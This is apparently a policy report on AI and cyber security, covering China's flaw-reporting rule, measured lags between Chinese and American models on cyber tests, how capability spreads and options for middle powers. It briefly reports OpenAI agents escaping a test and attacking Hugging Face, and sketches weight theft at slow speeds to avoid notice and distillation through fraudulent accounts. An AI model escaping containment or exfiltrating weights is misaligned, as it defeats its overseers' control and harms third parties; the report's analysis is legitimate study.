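A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to tell the industry ministry about a security flaw in their product within two days. It also bars anyone from publishing details before a patch is ready, unless the ministry agrees, and from passing unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that the Ministry of State Security had access to flaws reported under the rule. The rule's text only encourages independent researchers to report flaws, although SecurityWeek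 describes reporting as compulsory for them too. This difference may matter little in practice. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used free software, and told its maintainers in the United States. The industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry.

Benincasa thinks this rule gives China an advantage over democracies that may matter more than any difference between their AI models. The advantage depends on how long a flaw stays unpatched. If a maker reports a flaw within two days and takes the 90 days that Google's Project Zero normally allows to produce a patch, Chinese agencies know about the flaw for about 12 weeks before anyone can fix it. They have longer to use it against victims who install patches late. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese groups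 had used more zero-days in the year after the rule began. This fits Benincasa's view, but the groups could also have become better at finding flaws themselves.

The reporting rule produces a steady flow of flaws, but each is useful only briefly because the maker already knows about it and is working on a patch. A flaw that the NSA keeps secret may stay usable for years because the maker doesn't know about it. China's agencies can also keep secret the flaws they find themselves, but China has no publicly known equivalent of the American board.

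AI should make a state's ability to keep finding new exploits more important than the number it has stored. RAND estimates that a zero-day exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, so a state with 50 working exploits had to replace about seven a year. If AI made flaws come to light ten times faster, the average would fall to about eight months and the state would need about 72 replacements a year. This calculation is rough because it assumes that exploits stop working only when their flaws are discovered, whereas some stop working because programmers happen to rewrite the code, but the state would still need more replacements than before. A state that saved its exploits for a war ten years away would find most of them useless long before the war started.

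The same AI also makes it easier to build 72 exploits a year, so a state's asset is increasingly its ability to find new flaws. A country with the better model can also damage its rival's stock of exploits by helping defenders. When Mozilla patched those 270 Firefox flaws, any exploit that relied on one of them stopped working on updated machines, whether it belonged to China or the NSA.

OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* argues that this is unlikely to happen on any significant scale, because organisations already fail to fix the flaws they know about, so a tool that finds more of them mostly helps attackers. The article is an opinion piece with no new data. Its argument is more convincing for power stations and water plants than for browsers and phones, which update themselves.

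### Measuring the gap

Public tests of the gap compare American closed models with Chinese open-weight ones. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for an older American model with about the same score and counted the months between the two releases. The scores came from 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, and from AISI's longer cyber ranges. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry of the research organisation Epoch AI, later made a similar estimate for Z.ai's next model, using an index that combines results from many tests.

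| Chinese model | Test | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None, scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | Closed frontier at the time | 6 to 7 months |

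AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months is based on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. Barry's later figure doesn't confirm this, but he used a different measure, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again either. AISI also put less weight on the ranges than on the short tasks, because it had fewer ranges and because it's unclear whether a model that stops halfway through one lacked a skill or lost track of a long job.

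The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. AISI estimated in February that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, they can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as a model 4 months behind can (2^(4/4.7)), and about 2.8 times as long as one 7 months behind (2^(7/4.7)). If the best American model could reliably do jobs that take an expert ten hours, the best Chinese model would manage jobs of about 3.5 to 5.5 hours. Under AISI's earlier estimate of an 8-month doubling time, the factor would be only 1.4 to 1.8.

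### The Kimi K3 test

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then jointly tested a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, had released it on 16 July, and CAISI (2026) published the test results a week later.

The first test was ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can build working exploits for 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. Its score came entirely from earlier stages of the test, such as making the program crash. It never reached the final stage, full code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached that stage on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

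On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

One completion in ten gives only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, since a true rate of 1 per cent or 40 per cent could produce it. Kimi K3's zero on ExploitBench is much stronger evidence, because if the model could get full code execution on even 7 per cent of such flaws, it would have had about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

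CAISI called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the two institutes could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench. The Last Ones also has no defenders. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a malicious ordinary user, the practical gap may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores.

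Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones three months after Mythos Preview first did so in April, but it could not finish a browser exploit. A low success rate slows attacks on weakly defended networks more than it prevents them, because attackers can try again. A model that succeeds one time in ten needs 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, while one that succeeds seven times in ten needs two. Extra attempts can be cheap. AISI estimated that one long run cost $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But each failed attempt on a real network may set off an alarm, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite the NCSC's finding in March that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Extra attempts also help little with a task the model cannot do.

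### How long a lead lasts

AISI warned that its figures were not a forecast of how soon open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Jie Tang, who founded Z.ai and had a commercial reason to be optimistic, expected a Chinese model of Mythos's class before the first quarter of 2027. That would be up to nine months after Mythos Preview, a little longer than the measured lag. Anthropic's chief executive suggested 6 to 12 months.

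None of these estimates measures the cyber capability the two states actually have. American agencies can get a model before the public does. Open-weight models show only the minimum that China can do, because Chinese agencies may have versions that developers never published, or that their own specialists have trained further on stolen data and data from past operations.

The effects of a lead may also outlast it. If a state used a six-month lead to get into a few hundred important networks, it could keep some of that access for years, as Volt Typhoon did, even after its rival's models had caught up. If it instead used the time to help defenders patch flaws, those fixes would last too.

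### How capability spreads

Open release is the simplest route. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under its own licence, TechInformed reports. Running the model is harder than downloading it, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would take about 45 Nvidia H100 chips, on the assumption used earlier for a trillion-parameter model. A government can easily afford that many chips and a criminal can rent them, but the full model is too large to run on a compromised laptop.

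A developer can also copy a closed model by distillation, which means sending the stronger model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the replies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has made a similar accusation against Moonshot. The Decoder suggests that copying may explain Kimi K3's weak exploit scores. This is plausible, because American developers' safeguards block many requests to write exploits, so a developer copying their models would collect plenty of ordinary programming but few complete exploits. However, a model trained without any copying could have the same weakness, because full exploits are the hardest part of the test.

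Stealing a model's weights would close the gap with that model at once and give the thief a copy that the developer couldn't monitor. A trillion parameters at one byte each would take a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. A thief trying to avoid notice might copy them at a hundredth of that speed, which would take about nine days. Developers can make this harder by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. Insiders are also a risk. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and somebody put a copy online within about a week.

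The fourth route is through resellers, who open accounts in a permitted country and sell access to people elsewhere. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, yet the GTG-1002 operators used it. Buyers get the best current model without training anything, but its safeguards still apply, and the developer can close the accounts when it notices, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Resold access is therefore the least reliable route for an attacker, though it makes distillation easier.

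All four cost far less than building a frontier model from nothing, which is the main reason to doubt that any lead will last. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026), and a few months later it probably had the most capable open-weight model in the world. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a Google memo, leaked in 2023, which argued that AI developers had "no moat". The leaders have stayed ahead since then, but only by continuing to produce better models. Chip controls might make the lead last longer, because a follower that copies a method still needs computing power to train models and run thousands of agents.

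### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, the month of Kimi K3's release, American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Supporters of restrictions could point to the joint test, in which Kimi K3 attempted everything the evaluators asked. AISI had similarly found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that open models are months behind on capability and much further behind on safety. Another concern is the security of the code the models write. In 2025 CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone had designed it to do this, but a company that builds software with such a model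 has a reason to care whether or not it was deliberate.

An attack that same month illustrated the case for open-weight models. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, which used open-weight models in its defence, The Decoder reported. A defender who studies a live attack has to show the model malicious code, which a closed model may refuse to analyse. Open-weight models are also cheap, they can run inside an isolated network, and no government can switch them off. AISI itself uses them for safety research.

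The two sides disagree mostly about what a ban would achieve. An American ban would take Kimi K3 from people who obey American law, including many defenders, while foreign attackers who already have copies could keep using it. A ban might still slow the next Chinese model if Moonshot and Z.ai lost revenue from American customers. That effect is uncertain because both companies give their main product away and can sell services elsewhere. Restrictions make more sense as protection against hidden faults in the model, because a ministry that doesn't install the model cannot be harmed by code the model writes.

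The measures that followed were narrow. The White House's August framework left out open-weight models, and the October order on DeepSeek covered only federal civilian agencies' systems. American companies could still download Chinese models.

Beijing may do more than Washington to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Zhou described the ability to find flaws as a national strategic asset, and a government that agreed with him would not want a Chinese model comparable to Mythos on a public website where the NSA could download it. If China stopped publishing its best models, the measured lag of open-weight models would grow, and American analysts might mistake this for a Chinese failure to keep up.

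### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, issued a joint public warning. They said frontier models would change both attack and defence more than industry expected, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) called the warning unprecedented. The agencies gave the familiar advice to patch faster, control access and get the basics right. The Cipher Brief noted that outside experts who had examined the models took a similar view and did not consider them a wholly new kind of threat.

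One part of the agencies' warning, that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months, has held up well more than five months later. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and that prediction was out of date within months. According to Engadget, the NCSC now tells organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

They also expected capable models to become widely available within months. Kimi K3 partly fulfilled this within about five weeks. Anyone can now download it, and it sometimes takes over a small, weakly defended network. No published result for an open-weight model comes close to those of the Astra models, which the public can use only with safeguards.

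There is less evidence about actual attacks. Of the three recent AI-assisted attacks that The Jakarta Post mentions, two hit countries that signed the warning, Canada and Britain. That fits what the agencies said, but AI's role is still unclear, and attackers broke into government systems every year before 2026. The warning also gave no number of months or threshold for success, so almost any serious attack would seem to confirm it.

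Garbarino's claim of "weeks" is easier to check and has held up less well. A month after he spoke, the strongest Chinese model with public test results failed to complete any of 41 exploits. AISI has not yet published a Zero Energy result for any Chinese model, and the deadline for Tang's forecast of a Chinese Mythos is the end of December.

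## What can countries without leading AI companies do?

A country that hosts no leading AI company can be "denied the frontier for defence while facing near-frontier capability in offence", as Woodward and Rogoyski put it. Its ministries and hospitals use American models under ordinary contracts, which the US government can override by order, as it did in June. An attacker can still download an open-weight model that is a few months behind the strongest models, or rent a better one under a false name.

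Most countries have no leading AI company. The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI, and their companies have built virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The 90 per cent figure comes from a count Epoch AI published in June 2025, so the share may have changed since.

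The June withdrawal disrupted at least one ally's defences. Yoichi Iida, Japan's national cyber director, told Kyodo that it had affected vulnerability checks on important government systems, according to El Balad's *اليابان تتجه إلى توظيف الذكاء الاصطناعي المتطور في الدفاع السيبراني*. An interruption of less than three weeks probably did little lasting harm, and Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger lies mostly in the future, because basic security failures still cause most successful intrusions. But a country cannot stockpile access to a model. Taira Masaaki, a former Japanese digital minister, points out in *Japan Shifts to Proactive Cyberdefense* that oil importers could manage for a few months if a blockade closed the Strait of Hormuz, whereas a country cut off from a model loses it at once.

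Governments have six main options, and most will combine several. The costs of hosting and training are Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates.

| Option | Cost | Risk it reduces | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align with the United States or China | Political concessions, and often large purchases | Exclusion in normal times | The producer's chips, models and decisions in a crisis |
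| Negotiate guaranteed access | Little money, but something to bargain with | Withdrawal without notice | The producer keeping its promise |
| Host open-weight models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing all AI help at once, and exposing data abroad | Imported chips and other people's future models |
| Pool computing power with neighbours | Billions, shared | Too little capacity for any one country | Imported chips, and agreement on who goes first |
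| Train a frontier model | Billions, rising every year | Withdrawal of foreign models | Imported chips |
| Improve basic security | Mostly wages and new equipment | The most common intrusions | Patches from foreign software makers |

### What alignment buys

The United Arab Emirates has made the largest bet on aligning with the United States. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it agreed a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt AI campus. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return. Those limits may not cover published models, since CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists the UAE among five countries with a government-backed project that uses Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

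Abu Dhabi, for example, has budgeted $3.54 billion for a government AI cloud. Sensitive data stays in the emirate, but Oracle runs the service on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and both companies are American. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes the same division in general terms: the partner country decides how a system is set up and which rules govern its use, while the United States still controls or supplies the chips, frontier models and cloud services. In April the Commerce Department began taking applications for federal support from groups of American companies that want to sell complete AI packages abroad, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Buying a package gets a country a working system quickly, but it also lets Washington withhold several parts of that system instead of one.

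Chatham House sees some merit in alignment, since the next big advance in cyber capability is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China. But it objects that an aligned country has no guarantee of getting the best models in a crisis, and that building data centres does little for cyber defence. Events in June support the first objection. Britain and Japan were very closely aligned with the United States, but they had to wait while more than 100 American companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5, as Fatimah reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026).

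Aligning with China has a similar weakness. Kazakhstan built its national model with direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a base model that is not public. If Beijing restricted the next version, Kazakhstan would be in much the same position as the French companies that lost Fable.

### Which allies have got access, and on what terms

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate the kind of assurances that governments already seek for energy and weapons: published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and a remedy if access ends. Allies have obtained access since June, but it does not appear to be guaranteed.

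Britain's AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models. In September it said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, and press reports said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until an American review finished. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him saying that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute's access is for testing models, so it does not by itself let a British water company use one to check its pumps.

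OpenAI has been more generous with access for defence. Through Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders, it has supplied cyber models to ENISA (the EU's cyber agency), the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry. On 17 November it announced that NATO's communications agency was using them too. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month, about as many as 4,100 typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy, if both counts treat tokens the same way. NATO would notice the loss of a service it uses this heavily. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that the agency's head, Dylan Browne, said it would study its usage and compare rival products. That should make it easier to switch supplier. If all the rivals are American, though, switching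 won't protect NATO from a US government order to cut off access.

This access has already produced fixes. ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and the makers have published patches for all of them. In a wider review that used several frontier models to check 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 potential issues they assessed. Poland's cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers, and confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks the team had seen. OpenAI chose which results to publicise, but anyone can install the published patches.

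India's cyber response agency, CERT-In, received Claude Mythos in November but has chosen to test it only on small sets of data. An official told The Indian Express (*Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*) that the agency was wary of exposing government and infrastructure data to a model on servers it does not control. The article also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations, which makes that caution reasonable. But it also limits the benefit, because the model can't help defend important systems that it isn't shown.

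Japan is getting access piecemeal, mostly through companies. Google has offered its agencies, banks and infrastructure operators early use of a cyber model, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, and a tool for repairing code (Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*). The insurer Daiichi Life has approval to use Mythos but may not start until February 2027 (CNA's *Japan's Daiichi Life to deploy Anthropic's Mythos for cyber defence, Nikkei reports*). That would be ten months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, attackers could have a model comparable to Mythos Preview before the insurer finishes its first check.

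### Coordination among middle powers

Chatham House thinks middle powers would do better to work together than to compete for a superpower's favour. It suggests that they strengthen the existing network of AI testing bodies, whose members include the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan, so that it can share warnings and support rapid response teams during a crisis. They could also bargain as a bloc with AI companies, which need customers' trust and would not benefit if the systems they sell to collapsed. Countries such as Switzerland and Singapore could host private channels for talks if an AI-related cyber crisis broke out while the US and China were not speaking.

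None of this would produce a frontier model, and the companies' commercial interests did not stop the American government in June. Practical progress has also been slow. In September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, committed the EU to joint work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models, early warning and AI security. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) observed that her answer to the threat of AI hacking consisted of partnerships and a meeting.

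The best argument for coordination may be that patches can cross borders even when models cannot, though Chatham House does not make this argument. MikroTik's routers are now safer for a user in Nairobi who has never heard of Daybreak, provided she installs the update. Middle powers could therefore gain a lot by sharing results. If ten countries each have one agency with access to a frontier model, they can divide up the software they all use and tell each other what they find. Japan seems to be thinking along these lines. It plans to ask American AI companies for early access to vulnerability data (iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*), which would be useful to a country with no access to the model, but also to anyone who stole the data.

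Alignment and coordination also conflict less than Chatham House suggests. NATO and ENISA, both shared institutions, got their models from an American company. Small members such as Latvia probably get more this way than they could have negotiated alone.

### How independent are "sovereign" AI projects?

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for projects meant to give them more control over the technology. The CNAS index counted 184 of these in 67 countries by June 2026. The share with a foreign partner was about 70 per cent in the index's April edition and just over 60 per cent in its August update. In both, four-fifths of those partnerships involved an American company. American companies therefore take part in about half of all the projects, down from about 56 per cent.

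The index counts only partners that a project discloses, so it may overstate this apparent move towards independence. The disclosed partners of South Korea's A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model, are all Korean, but its developers trained it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the index. CNAS says that a national data centre built to escape American cloud companies mostly moves the dependence to another layer of American technology.

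Many of these projects have little to do with cyber defence, but security is a growing motive. Japan's draft revision of its national AI plan, published in June, calls for inspections of important government systems and a bigger role for the country's AI safety institute in testing advanced models (Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats*). Independent testing is one of the cheaper forms of control, at tens of millions of dollars a year including staff training. Without it, a government has to rely on a foreign company's own account of what its model can do. Chatham House notes that the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, also pushes other governments towards models they can run themselves, because it lets US authorities demand data from companies based in the United States.

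### Training at home or with neighbours

About 40 per cent of the model projects in the index now train a model from scratch. Two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, less than a fortieth of the 2.8 trillion in China's Kimi K3. These models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, Switzerland's national model, and the adapted version now translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's models.

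Frontier models cost far more. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that each frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. South Korea is one of the richest and most technically advanced countries outside the two producers, but its A.X K1 model used at most 1,536 chips for about 73 days. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, that is about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the threshold in America's abandoned export rule for model weights.

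Better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so a country that waits two years needs only an eighth as much. A determined state can therefore always build a model that matches an old frontier one, but by then it can probably download a better one for free. For cyber defence, training from scratch makes sense mainly as insurance in case developers stop publishing good weights. Taira's party in Japan has rejected the race to build general-purpose models. He would rather Japan became indispensable in areas such as AI for robots, which would also give it bargaining power.

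The EU is trying to pool resources through its InvestAI programme, which aims to raise €200 billion. The programme began with plans for four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* reported seven planned sites at the end of November, in addition to 19 smaller "AI factories". If all seven are the size first planned, they will have about 700,000 chips in total. Colossus 2, a single American site, already has about 550,000, and its owner plans to expand it to a million.

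A blueprint presented at the same news conference proposes raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15 per cent. According to the CNAS figures, all countries except the United States and China together have about 10 per cent, so this would be a huge change in only a few years. Europe would still import the chips, and its industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. The case for pooling capacity to run models is stronger than the case for pooling it to catch up. Members would have to agree in advance whose work goes first, since a serious attack might hit several of them in the same week.

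### Spending on patches instead

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a poorer state would almost certainly get more protection now from basic security than from training a model. Basic security still has much room for improvement. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that 45 per cent of the IT service providers ENISA surveyed took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems. These companies run other organisations' computers, so one slow provider can expose hundreds of customers. Yet EU states average 90 out of 100 for supply-chain security in ENISA's index, which measures national policy and practice.

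The earlier patching calculation suggests that faster patching matters most, since a provider that takes three months to install a patch gains very little from finding flaws sooner. If both sides search ten times faster than at the starting point and patches take three months to install, the attacker finds a flaw in time in 81 per cent of cases. A better AI model that doubled the defender's search speed would cut this only to 77 per cent, while installing patches within two weeks would cut it to 45 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, but the result doesn't depend much on them.

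Basic security also leaves a country less exposed to foreign decisions than any other option, although the country still needs Microsoft and Cisco to keep sending updates. Basic security does less to protect equipment that nobody can safely patch, which is common in power grids.

### A power grid operator

Suppose a country of ten million people wants AI to help defend its electricity grid, and decides to host Kimi K3 itself. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which would cost about $2 million to $3 million at the price per chip of a large cluster. Two sites would cost $4 million to $6 million. A small buyer would probably pay more. Two sites are worth having because a data centre at home is also a target. Clancy and Naugle mention Iran's use of drones against data centres. The larger sums in the table would pay for a system serving the whole government.

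The country should keep its own copy of the weights, because a hosting company can close its service just as Anthropic did. American restrictions on Chinese models could also put pressure on allies that use those models. In July a group representing 179 founders and technology companies urged Washington to distinguish between services that a foreign adversary operates and published weights that users run domestically. If American officials accept this distinction, the grid operator's position will be much safer.

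The hosted model could do most of the daily work, such as sorting through alarms and logs, writing rules to detect known attacks, reviewing the operator's own code and deciding which patches matter most. Woodward and Rogoyski list all of these as tasks that don't need a frontier model. The model could also attack a copy of the operator's office network to look for obvious weaknesses. Kimi K3 got about halfway through The Last Ones on average, so it should find an exposed server or a reused password. And because the data never leaves the country, the operator can let the model see the whole network, which CERT-In considers too risky with Mythos.

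Kimi K3 failed on browser exploits, so it would be much less useful for finding deep flaws in substation control software, or for testing whether the network could survive an attacker with an Astra model. However, the operator may not need to look for those flaws itself, since it seldom has the source code and the manufacturer does. Hitachi (2026) has joined Project Glasswing and is using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in the infrastructure software it makes, including software for the energy industry. A grid operator can benefit from this work without an Anthropic account, and a government could require every supplier of grid equipment to run similar checks.

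Repairs would still be slow. *Middle powers in the age of Anthropic’s Mythos* (Stephens, 2026) reports that many power plants have gone years without updates because changing one component can disrupt others. Operators need to isolate those machines and have staff who can run the grid by hand, which is the kind of fallback Estonia's doctrine demands.

If the US government cut off foreign users again, the operator's own model would still sort alarms as before, and the flaws that manufacturers had already fixed would stay fixed. But the country would immediately lose its frontier-level tests. Hitachi might also lose access to Mythos because it is a Japanese company, and new flaws in its products would then take longer to find.

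A few weeks of this would be tolerable, but a year could be serious if good open-weight releases also stopped. If the operator's model was seven months behind the best models at the start of that year, it would be 19 months behind by the end. At AISI's February rate of progress, the best models could then complete tasks about 16 times as long as the operator's model could. The operator's chips would also wear out, and it might not be able to buy more.

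Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regularly testing the switch from foreign models to the domestic one. The operator could turn off its foreign services for a day every few months and see which jobs stop. It may find that a contractor's monitoring tool depends on an American model that nobody had listed.

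## Could AI-enabled cyber operations start or widen a conflict?

Governments have been hacking each other for more than thirty years, and no hack is publicly known to have started a war between them. Escalation means a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. A state can escalate by doing more of the same, such as disabling ten power stations after a rival disabled one, or by using a different kind of weapon, such as answering a hack with a missile strike.

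Cyber operations have rarely started or widened a conflict in the public record. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) cites a survey by Brandon Valeriano and colleagues of incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014. States tended to respond only to the less serious intrusions, usually with about the same severity. Borghard and Lonergan knew of only two cases in which a state had answered hacking with physical force: an American drone campaign against the Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas's hackers in 2019. Neither response widened the conflict, but the Islamic State and Hamas could have done little more to the United States or Israel than they were already doing.

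Very few of the known incidents took place in the situation that worries people most, a militarised crisis between two nuclear-armed powers of similar strength, so they are a weaker guide to what would happen in one. Researchers use "militarised crisis" for a confrontation in which important national interests are at stake, war has become more likely and time is short, according to the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*

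### Why hacking is a poor way to escalate

Borghard and Lonergan give four reasons. The first is that a state may have no suitable way to retaliate when it wants one. In a crisis, a president can order attacks only on networks that the state's hackers have already entered, which may include a tourism ministry but not an air-defence system. As the two sides fight, each patches its own systems and the other loses access. Rebuilding that access takes time, which gives leaders a chance to calm down and talk.

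The second is that the damage is usually limited. Hackers cut power to 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, but only for a few hours. Borghard and Lonergan use Hurricane Sandy as an example of a much worse outage. The storm left more than 8.5 million people in the United States without power in 2012. About 50 people died because of the long outages, which is a serious toll but far fewer than a few air raids could kill.

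They also wrote in 2019 that nobody had been reported to have died as a direct result of a cyber attack. But in 2025 a London hospital trust said that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death.

Third, an attack can expose an intruder who was quietly reading the enemy's files, and it uses up preparation that may have taken a hundred times as much work as the attack itself. Fourth, a hack seldom causes the kind of public horror that pushes leaders to respond with bombs.

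Borghard and Lonergan do see one dangerous case, in which a government determined to escalate may use missiles because its hackers have nothing ready.

Maschmeyer offers a related explanation in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He argues that hackers want speed (a short time between starting an operation and having an effect), intensity (severe damage, or damage to many targets) and control over the target and what happens to it, but that improving one tends to weaken the other two. NotPetya, for example, caused enormous damage but spread to companies all over the world.

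Maschmeyer tested this on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. He chose a hard test for his theory, because Russia is a leading cyber power that had years to work against a much weaker opponent, and it should have overcome the trade-off if anyone could. His evidence, which includes interviews in Ukraine, leaked Russian documents and forensic reports, supports the theory, but it covers one conflict and mostly one attacker.

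Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that Maschmeyer's assessment ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) maintained in his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, that operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If Maschmeyer is right, leaders will find hacking least useful in a crisis, when they most want results.

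Public opinion may also hold leaders back. In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to hypothetical attacks that did the same damage through either hacking or physical weapons. People were less willing to retaliate with force after a hack. The study is part of what slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) call the "effects-based vs. means-based debate" over whether states respond to the harm an attack does or to the weapon used.

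The experiments assigned each person a scenario at random, so they are good evidence that the weapon affects what people say in a survey, but weaker evidence of how a president would respond who had just learned that hundreds of citizens were dead.

### What autonomous agents might change

Several of these limits come from a shortage of skilled people. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that Russian cyber operations became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine because the attackers had used up what they'd prepared. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites this as a constraint AI could relax.

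The article summarises a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". These would be able to carry out, without human help, an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least $1 million. Twenty hackers working full-time for three months put in nearly 10,000 hours. A human expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, so a model that completes it has done about a five-hundredth of the work in such an operation.

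The institute thinks such agents could be technically feasible before the end of the decade. It bases this estimate on current trends and accepts that extending them has obvious limits. The results on Zero Energy suggest that progress has been fast, but those runs lasted only hours and nobody was trying to remove the models.

In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, a paper for a conference at MIT and Harvard, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that AI is making cyber operations a rival to physical force. They think AI eases Maschmeyer's trade-off because an agent that keeps finding new ways in can lose one and use another, and an agent that watches a target continuously can adapt when the target changes.

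One paper proposes comparing how fast an attacker disables systems with how fast the victim restores them. If the attacker disables 12 a day and the victim repairs 10, 60 are out of action after a month and the number keeps rising. For the victim, damage that recurs faster than engineers can repair it is much like permanent damage. But the attacker has to keep getting into new systems, and the victim can disconnect the ones that matter most. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet calibrated this measure for any real industry.

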